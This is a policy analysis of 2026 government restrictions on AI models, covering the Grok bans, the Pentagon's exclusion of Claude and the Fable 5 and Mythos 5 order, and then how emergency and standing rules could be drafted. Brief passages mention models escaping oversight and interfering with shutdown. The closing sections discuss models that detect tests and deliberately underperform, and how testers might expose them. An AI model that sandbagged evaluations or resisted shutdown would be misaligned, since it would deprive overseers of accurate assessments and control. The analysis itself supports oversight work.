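Laws that define software by what it does can cover those apps, as the EU's new ban on undressing software does. A British offence that came into force in February 2026 applies to anyone who creates an intimate image of an adult without their consent, whatever software they use. The British government also promised to outlaw the tools.

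Ministers first described the ban on tools as covering apps whose only purpose was to make fake nude images. Grok, the chatbot that had caused the outcry, has many other uses, so it could have fallen outside that ban. A ban on any tool able to make such images would cover Grok, but also ordinary photo editors. Legislators could instead require general-purpose tools to have working safeguards against this use, and inspectors could test those safeguards with a fixed set of requests.

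### The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, restricted Anthropic's model Claude because it wanted looser limits on the model, whereas regulators in Italy and Indonesia wanted stricter limits on a chatbot. The Pentagon had been using Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

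Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeal court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar terms, and the company refused.

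The government responded with several bans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists three: President Trump and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On 6 March the department's chief information officer also ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

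The department argues that military software must be available for every lawful purpose, and that a supplier that objects to some of them might interfere with the model. Anthropic argues that the government was punishing it for its views and for keeping its safety limits. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the company raised an apparent contradiction in court: the department wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while other contractors could not use it.

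Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. She found unlawful retaliation and a denial of due process, according to MeriTalk, and sided with Anthropic on nearly all its claims, Law&Crime reported. But in March she wrote that the department could still move to other AI providers by lawful means, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*, and her August ruling also left it free to do so.

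In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. It upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

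On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it reverses this one too, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The wider ban on doing any business with Anthropic remains blocked.

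### What the Pentagon used instead

The replacement was well under way before the appeal ruling. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the military's classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that users of Maven, a military data-analysis system, had switched to OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The department had apparently missed its own 180-day deadline for removing Claude, which fell on 2 September if counted from 6 March.

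Michael said that Maven's users liked ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He had led the department's side of the dispute, so he had an interest in the switch looking successful. Another official told Vincent that he got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. That comparison unfairly favors Claude, because the official also complained that the government's platform could not run AI agents or connect to an inbox, problems that a better model would not have fixed.

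The military still uses frontier AI models, but the exclusion clearly changed who supplies them. It now has several suppliers instead of one, and Michael called depending on any single company a mistake. It is harder to tell whether the practice changed. If officials use ChatGPT or Grok only for tasks that Anthropic had allowed, little changed except the vendor. If they use them for the surveillance or autonomous weapons that Anthropic's terms ruled out, the ban expanded the practice. To find out, an inspector would have to compare the new contracts with the old one and examine records of use, many of which are classified.

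### Two Claude models offline for 18 days

The US government restricted Anthropic again on 12 June 2026, this time by naming two models. The Commerce Department ordered the company to block foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, days after their release. The order applied to foreigners both inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*.

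Anthropic took both models down for everyone, saying it had no other way to comply with the order. Americans therefore lost access to models they were still allowed to use. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

The concern was hacking. Anthropic said in a blog post, cited in ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, letting the model discover and potentially exploit software flaws. The government lifted the order after 18 days. Fable 5 became widely available, but Anthropic could offer Mythos 5, the more powerful model, only to government-approved American organisations.

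In the same week, a competitor, OpenAI, said it would temporarily place a similar limit on its new GPT-5.6 Sol, restricting it to government-approved customers. It did so at the administration's request, without a formal order. In June, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models before release. A control on two named models was becoming a general way to handle powerful new models, although nobody had yet worked out the details.

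### Which restrictions lasted

| Restriction | How long it lasted | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Four weeks | OpenAI added privacy controls |
| DeepSeek in Italy | No fixed end date | Other companies could still offer the model |
| Grok in Malaysia and Indonesia | Two to three weeks | X restricted some image features |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Still in force in November 2026 | The Pentagon changed supplier |
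| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | Fable 5 returned to general use, and Mythos 5 to approved users |

The companies changed their products when they wanted a market back and could satisfy the regulator with a new setting or form. DeepSeek's record fits this explanation. It rejected Italy's authority over it, but after South Korea's privacy regulator got new downloads of the app suspended in February 2025, DeepSeek revised its privacy policy and returned to the app stores that April. Anthropic could also have kept its Pentagon contracts by accepting the new terms, but it refused, and the Pentagon had other suppliers.

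When a block ends within weeks, the company has a strong reason to promise improvements but less reason to maintain them. Malaysia and Indonesia could have tested Grok with the same image requests before lifting their blocks and again some months later, then published both results. Italy could have tracked how many people used the new objection form and what OpenAI did with their requests. Without such checks, the best public evidence on Grok comes from a few journalists who tested it on their own photos.

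## Drafting a restriction on frontier AI models

The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 did not, on its face, cover a third model with the same hacking skills. It ended too soon to show what would have happened if Anthropic had released a lightly changed version under a new name. The text of a longer restriction needs to specify how it applies to such a version. Its drafter also has to decide whom it binds, who tests the model and when the restriction ends.

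### What to restrict

A restriction that names one model suits an emergency because the government needs evidence about only that model. But it does not cover rivals' models with the same abilities, and it may not cover the developer's next release.

A compute threshold covers any model whose training took more than a set number of operations. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) sets the threshold at 10²⁶, or 100 trillion trillion. Developers plan their training runs, so they know in advance whether the rule will apply. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says that when larger training runs were the main source of new abilities, regulators could track the chips and energy and roughly predict what the next model would do. That link is weakening because developers also improve results by letting a model reason for longer before it answers,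 and a training threshold does not count the computing power this takes.

Thresholds also age. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, although better training methods can make smaller models more capable. (The July text prints the threshold as "10 × 26", which read literally is 260 operations. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the intended figure, 10²⁶.)

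Representative Ted Lieu's bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), measures compute by cost instead. It covers systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. A model that would cost $400 million to train today would no longer be covered if prices halved twice, although it would be as capable as before. Officials would have to update the definition every year, which could fix this.

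A capability-class rule based on tests comes closer to what regulators fear. It can cover a small dangerous model and leave out a large harmless one, but only if there is a trusted test. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, objects that the methods for evaluating severe risks do not yet exist. The objection is probably too pessimistic about hacking, where testers can count the networks a model breaks into, but it is fairer for biological weapons, where the decisive experiment would be unethical.

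A function-based rule would restrict what people do with a model. Koonin (2026), a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that regulating applications is broadly feasible, but that compliance with rules on developing frontier models is hard to verify. A function-based rule also leaves researchers free to study the model. But it would add little to existing laws against crimes such as hacking a hospital, and it would do little about a model that acts without instructions.

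The remaining option is to regulate the developer. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This approach avoids most arguments about whether an updated model counts as a new one. It can also cover company practices that aren't part of any single model, such as how well a company guards its files and what its staff do with unreleased models.

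In the US, New York's amended RAISE Act defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would put extra duties on developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would have further duties.

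There are good objections to the developer approach. The FRONTIER Act's extra duties apply only to companies that exceed both its spending and revenue limits, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion but earned only $30 million would escape them. Company size also matters less once a model's weights are public, since small firms can then run it too. And halting a developer would stop its harmless products along with the dangerous one.

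Developer rules therefore suit standing duties better than emergency halts. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's revenue and spending determine whether it must publish a safety plan and accept outside assessment, but an emergency order could restrict a single model from any developer that had trained one above the compute threshold.

### When a changed model is still the same model

Developers keep changing their models, so a restriction needs a test for whether a changed model still counts as the restricted one. Suppose a company called Tarn trained a model, M, with 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

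The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address whether a changed model counts as a new one under the EU's AI Act. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), later changes by the original developer are part of the same model's lifecycle and never create a new model. Tarn could therefore fine-tune M (train it further on selected examples) as often as it liked, and its duties would still apply.

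Under a different test, another company that modifies M becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of M's training compute, which here means more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning M with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 7% of the original compute, would fall well below that threshold.

Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* describes the one-third threshold as a rough sign of a "significant change" in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission expects modifiers to exceed it only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*. A high threshold makes sense for paperwork, which would otherwise burden every small firm that adapts a model.

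The same compute threshold would be a poor test for a ban. Someone can remove a model's safeguards with very little compute, and a firm could spend more than 10²⁶ operations training M in medicine and leave its hacking ability intact. A drafter could borrow the lifecycle rule for the original developer, but a modified model should not be exempt from a ban just because modifying it took a lot of compute.

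California and New York apply their rules to models above a threshold of training computation. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's SB 53 counts the original training plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 3 × 10²⁵ therefore crosses the threshold, with a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶. Without this rule, the developer could stay below the threshold by splitting one large training run into two.

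New York's original law also covered distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A distilled model counted if its computing cost exceeded $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The amended law, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates to March 2026, follows California's definition more closely. The amendment spares developers from working with two definitions, but it drops the distillation clause, so a small model that reproduces a frontier model's abilities can fall outside the law.

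Counting the larger model's compute towards the smaller one would close this gap. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting these "teacher" models, and warns that developers could game the total if the rules let them leave out abandoned branches of a project. But if the teacher's compute always counts in full, a tiny email-sorting program trained on M's answers would count as a frontier AI model.

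US patent law has another test for whether a ban still covers a product after it has been changed. TiVo held a patent on technology for digital video recorders, and a court barred EchoStar from selling receivers that infringed it. EchoStar then replaced the feature that detected "start codes" in the video with a statistical estimate, and TiVo asked the court to find it in contempt.

In 2011 the federal appeals court for patents held that TiVo had to prove both that EchoStar's new product was "not more than colorably different" from the old one and that it still infringed the patent (*En Banc Federal Circuit Clarifies Law of Contempt* 2011). The comparison had to concern the parts that had infringed, not "randomly chosen" features, according to Finnegan's *Spotlight Info* (2011). The court sent the question of colorable difference back to the lower court because EchoStar had replaced the start-code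 feature, which had been part of TiVo's original proof (Finnegan 2011).

The injunction also ordered EchoStar to disable the recorder in eight named receiver models. According to Midpage's *TiVo Inc. v. EchoStar Corp*, the appeals court upheld the contempt finding on that part. Naming the models made this part of the order narrower but much easier to enforce.

For an AI model, the relevant features would be the ones that led to the restriction. If the government restricted M because it could break into company networks, a new voice or better French would not make the next version a different model, but better safeguards might if they worked. This test is flexible, but the party seeking contempt needs clear and convincing evidence, and the arguments can take a long time. A patent also lists what it covers, while a model has no such list, so the order has to supply one. The FRONTIER Act would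 require each emergency order to describe the source of the risk "with reasonable particularity".

### Internal use, other hosts and exemptions

A developer can withdraw a model from sale and keep using it. The FRONTIER Act would therefore allow orders against internal use and further development as well as release. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only companies that offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it might not cover a model kept in-house.

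In a September letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, a coalition called for examining models before internal as well as external deployment (ARI (2026)). The coalition cited recent cases of models escaping human oversight, which can happen before any customer has access. But a complete ban on internal use would stop engineers from finding and fixing the cause. The FRONTIER Act would allow a partial order, so the government could permit tests on an isolated network and forbid all other uses. Inspectors would need the company's usage logs to check compliance.

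Other hosts are harder to cover. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. That would include a cloud company that runs M under a contract with Tarn. It probably would not include an unconnected firm that had already downloaded M's weights, and the government could not order that firm to stop unless it had trained a frontier model of its own. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only large operators, regardless of who trained the model.

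A drafter could instead forbid anyone to provide M. Small hosts would then be breaking the law too, but so might a university that keeps a copy for safety research. In the EU, when one company builds another's model into a product, the original developer keeps the duties for the model and the second company is responsible for the product, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

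Both American bills have broad exemptions. The FRONTIER Act leaves "lawful activity of the Federal Government" out of its definition of catastrophic risk. The government may need a restricted model to defend its own networks, but an exemption can preserve a programme without its safeguards, as happened with section 8131 on Total Information Awareness. A restriction could require exempt agencies to keep the same usage logs and access controls as the developer.

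The AI Kill Switch Act exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. This protects hobbyists and students, but a model that can attack a power station is just as dangerous when it is offered for free.

### Who runs the tests

Developers know their models best and can test them earliest, but they lose money if a model fails. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside assessor with access to unredacted records. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

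The developer would still choose and pay the assessor, as Meta did with the reviewer of its housing ads. The bill tries to limit this conflict of interest with licensing rules and by having the Government Accountability Office review the assessors' independence each year. The government could reduce the conflict further by assigning assessors itself and collecting the fees from developers.

Testing was also the main dispute in Senate talks on a separate bill, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senator Amy Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The government can use classified knowledge about weapons in its tests, but it needs enough skilled staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the official who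 would license assessors and decide what counts as a "substantial modification". The rules on both are due within 180 days.

### Powers to halt one model

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can already require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It has been able to enforce this article since 2 August 2026. The table compares this power with the two House bills.

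| Point | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | European Commission | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary |
| Trigger | Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident, such as loss of control or unintended conduct that kills ten people |
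| What it can stop | Supply in the EU | Development, release and internal use | Services offered to others |
| How long | No fixed term | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 at a time | No fixed term |
| Maximum civil penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act would let the government intervene before anyone is hurt, but only if the government could show that a catastrophe was imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes a mismatch between the bill's reporting requirements and its power to halt models. Developers would have to report several kinds of incident that involve no harm, such as a loss of control, but the government could halt a model only over a very large risk.

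Under the AI Kill Switch Act, only an incident could trigger a shutdown, but the incident need not cause harm. It would be enough for a model to interfere with a lawful instruction to shut down. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This prevents a successful safety test from triggering a shutdown, but the exclusion could also apply when a model escapes from a test into other people's computers. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ends when the model gets out.

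Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with nearly the same harm threshold as the FRONTIER Act, but a judge in Washington would have to approve any halt, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). This requirement protects the company from political pressure, but it also means finding a judge who can assess highly technical evidence within hours.

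None of the American proposals had become law by late November 2026. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Three House members released an outline of another bill on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), a day after California published its own recommendations. In *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, Bureau of AI objects that the latest proposals assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe but do not define what evidence would show one, and that nobody has tested the shutdown procedures.

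The US government has blocked models without a statute for doing so. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases on unspecified criteria. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. But this limit would not apply if an official gave a different reason, such as the supply-chain risk that the Pentagon cited against Claude.

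An expiry date forces the government to re-examine the evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would need a new finding for every 90-day renewal and would have to lift the order earlier if the risk had passed. But a busy or unwilling official could let the order lapse while the model was still as dangerous as before. Publishing the latest test results before each deadline would at least make that visible.

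Court review involves a similar trade-off. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could generally not challenge a provisional order in court until the government issued a final one, though it could ask the commerce department for a hearing. A mistaken order could therefore keep a product offline for 45 days. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but this would not suspend the order. The company could also go to an appeals court.

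Businesses that have built a model into their work also need protection, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises. Lieu's bill calls for officials to consider slowing a system down or moving users to an earlier version before shutting it off. An earlier version is a good fallback only if it lacks the dangerous ability.

### Model M and five successors

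Suppose the government restricts M because it can break into well-defended company networks without help. M's weights were briefly public, and an unconnected firm kept a copy. The drafter is choosing between four wordings:

- **Name:** "Tarn shall not provide or use M."
- **Name plus successors:** "Tarn shall not provide or use M, any copy or modified version of M, or any model trained in substantial part on M's outputs."
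- **Compute:** "No one shall provide or use a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later changes, without a licence."
- **Capability test:** "No one shall provide or use a model that can break into at least half the networks in the official test, without a licence."

Tarn makes the first four successors in the table. The unconnected firm hosts the last.

| Successor | Name | Name plus successors | Compute | Capability test |
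| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same weights, new name | Missed if read literally | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Fine-tuned with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, new name | Missed | Covered | Covered, at 3.2 × 10²⁶ | Depends on the result |
| Small model distilled from M with 4 × 10²⁴ | Missed | Covered | Missed | Depends on the result |
| Retrained from scratch with 5 × 10²⁶, new name | Missed | Missed, unless it learned mainly from M's outputs | Covered | Depends on the result |
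| M on the other firm's servers | Missed | Missed | Covered | Covered |

A court would probably treat the renamed copy as M, since the two differ only in name. The order could remove any doubt by including a digital fingerprint of M's file, though the fingerprint would not match the fine-tuned version. Banning M by name can also cover too much, because the ban would apply to a later, harmless model if Tarn named it "M".

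The successor clause covers the fine-tuned and distilled models regardless of what they can do. This is too broad if Tarn fine-tuned M to remove its hacking skills or distilled it into a small model for writing emails. The clause doesn't cover the model retrained from scratch, which is likely to be at least as capable as M. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, but it covers distilled models only if the company developed them after receiving the order, so it would not cover a model that Tarn had distilled a week earlier.

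Neither named wording covers the other firm, because both bind only Tarn. Changing "Tarn" to "no one" would cover that firm on paper, but the government would still have to find the copy, which could be on a server abroad.

By contrast, the compute rule would require a licence for every large model on the market, including those that cannot hack anything. But it would miss the distilled model, which used only 4% of the threshold. Adding M's training compute would bring the total to 3.04 × 10²⁶ and cover the distilled model, but it would also cover the program that writes polite emails.

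The capability test gives the most sensible results if it works. It leaves out the fine-tuned version if the hacking skills are gone, and covers the retrained model if they remain. It would miss a model that scored just below the limit, or one that was dangerous in a different way, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. It would also cover tools that security teams use to attack their own networks, so the licence would have to permit that use.

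### A quick order and a standing rule

A named order and a capability-class rule can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The government could use a named order with a successor clause to halt M on the first day, while testers measured what M could do. If they confirmed the danger, the standing capability-class rule would take over and apply equally to Tarn, its rivals and outside hosts. If they did not, the named order would lapse.

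The standing rule also makes it harder for the government to use emergency orders against a company it dislikes. An official who halted only Tarn's model would have to explain why a rival's model with the same test score was still on sale.

A standing rule needs a way to decide which models to test, since nobody can test them all. Compute is a useful trigger for testing. The rule could require tests of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and of any model distilled from one that had already failed. A large but harmless model would then be tested but not banned.

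A model near the limit can pass or fail by luck. If the official test has 20 networks, a model whose true success rate is 45% will break into at least half of them about 41% of the time. With 200 networks, the figure falls to about 9%. Results also depend on the tools and time that testers give the model, so a test with poor tools can make a dangerous model look safe. The rule should specify good tools and a large test set, and require a second round for scores near the limit.

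A model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which is a harder problem. Some recent models show signs of detecting evaluations, and a larger test set would not help if a model failed every task on purpose. Testers can make the tasks look like ordinary work, or train a copy of the model on the task to see whether a hidden skill appears. Both methods need deep access to the model, and neither is certain to work.

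The two House bills treat this kind of deception differently. The AI Kill Switch Act counts concealing a capability from a monitoring system as an incident, except during structured testing, when a model would have the most reason to conceal it. The FRONTIER Act excludes deception only in tests designed to provoke it, so a model's deception of its developer in an ordinary skills test could count if it undermined the developer's controls and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

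A model that fails to break into the networks may lack the skill or may be hiding it, whereas one that breaks in has shown that it can, however it behaves elsewhere. The standing rule could therefore treat a break-in as enough to restrict a model, but require evidence beyond a failed attempt before clearing one, such as records of what it has done in real use.

This puts more of the burden on developers and would keep some harmless models offline longer. The delay is easier to justify for a model that has already caused an incident than for a new one that merely used a lot of compute. For a new model, the government could allow release to a few monitored customers while testing continues. If a developer refuses to give testers the access they need, the government would have a good reason to keep the restriction.
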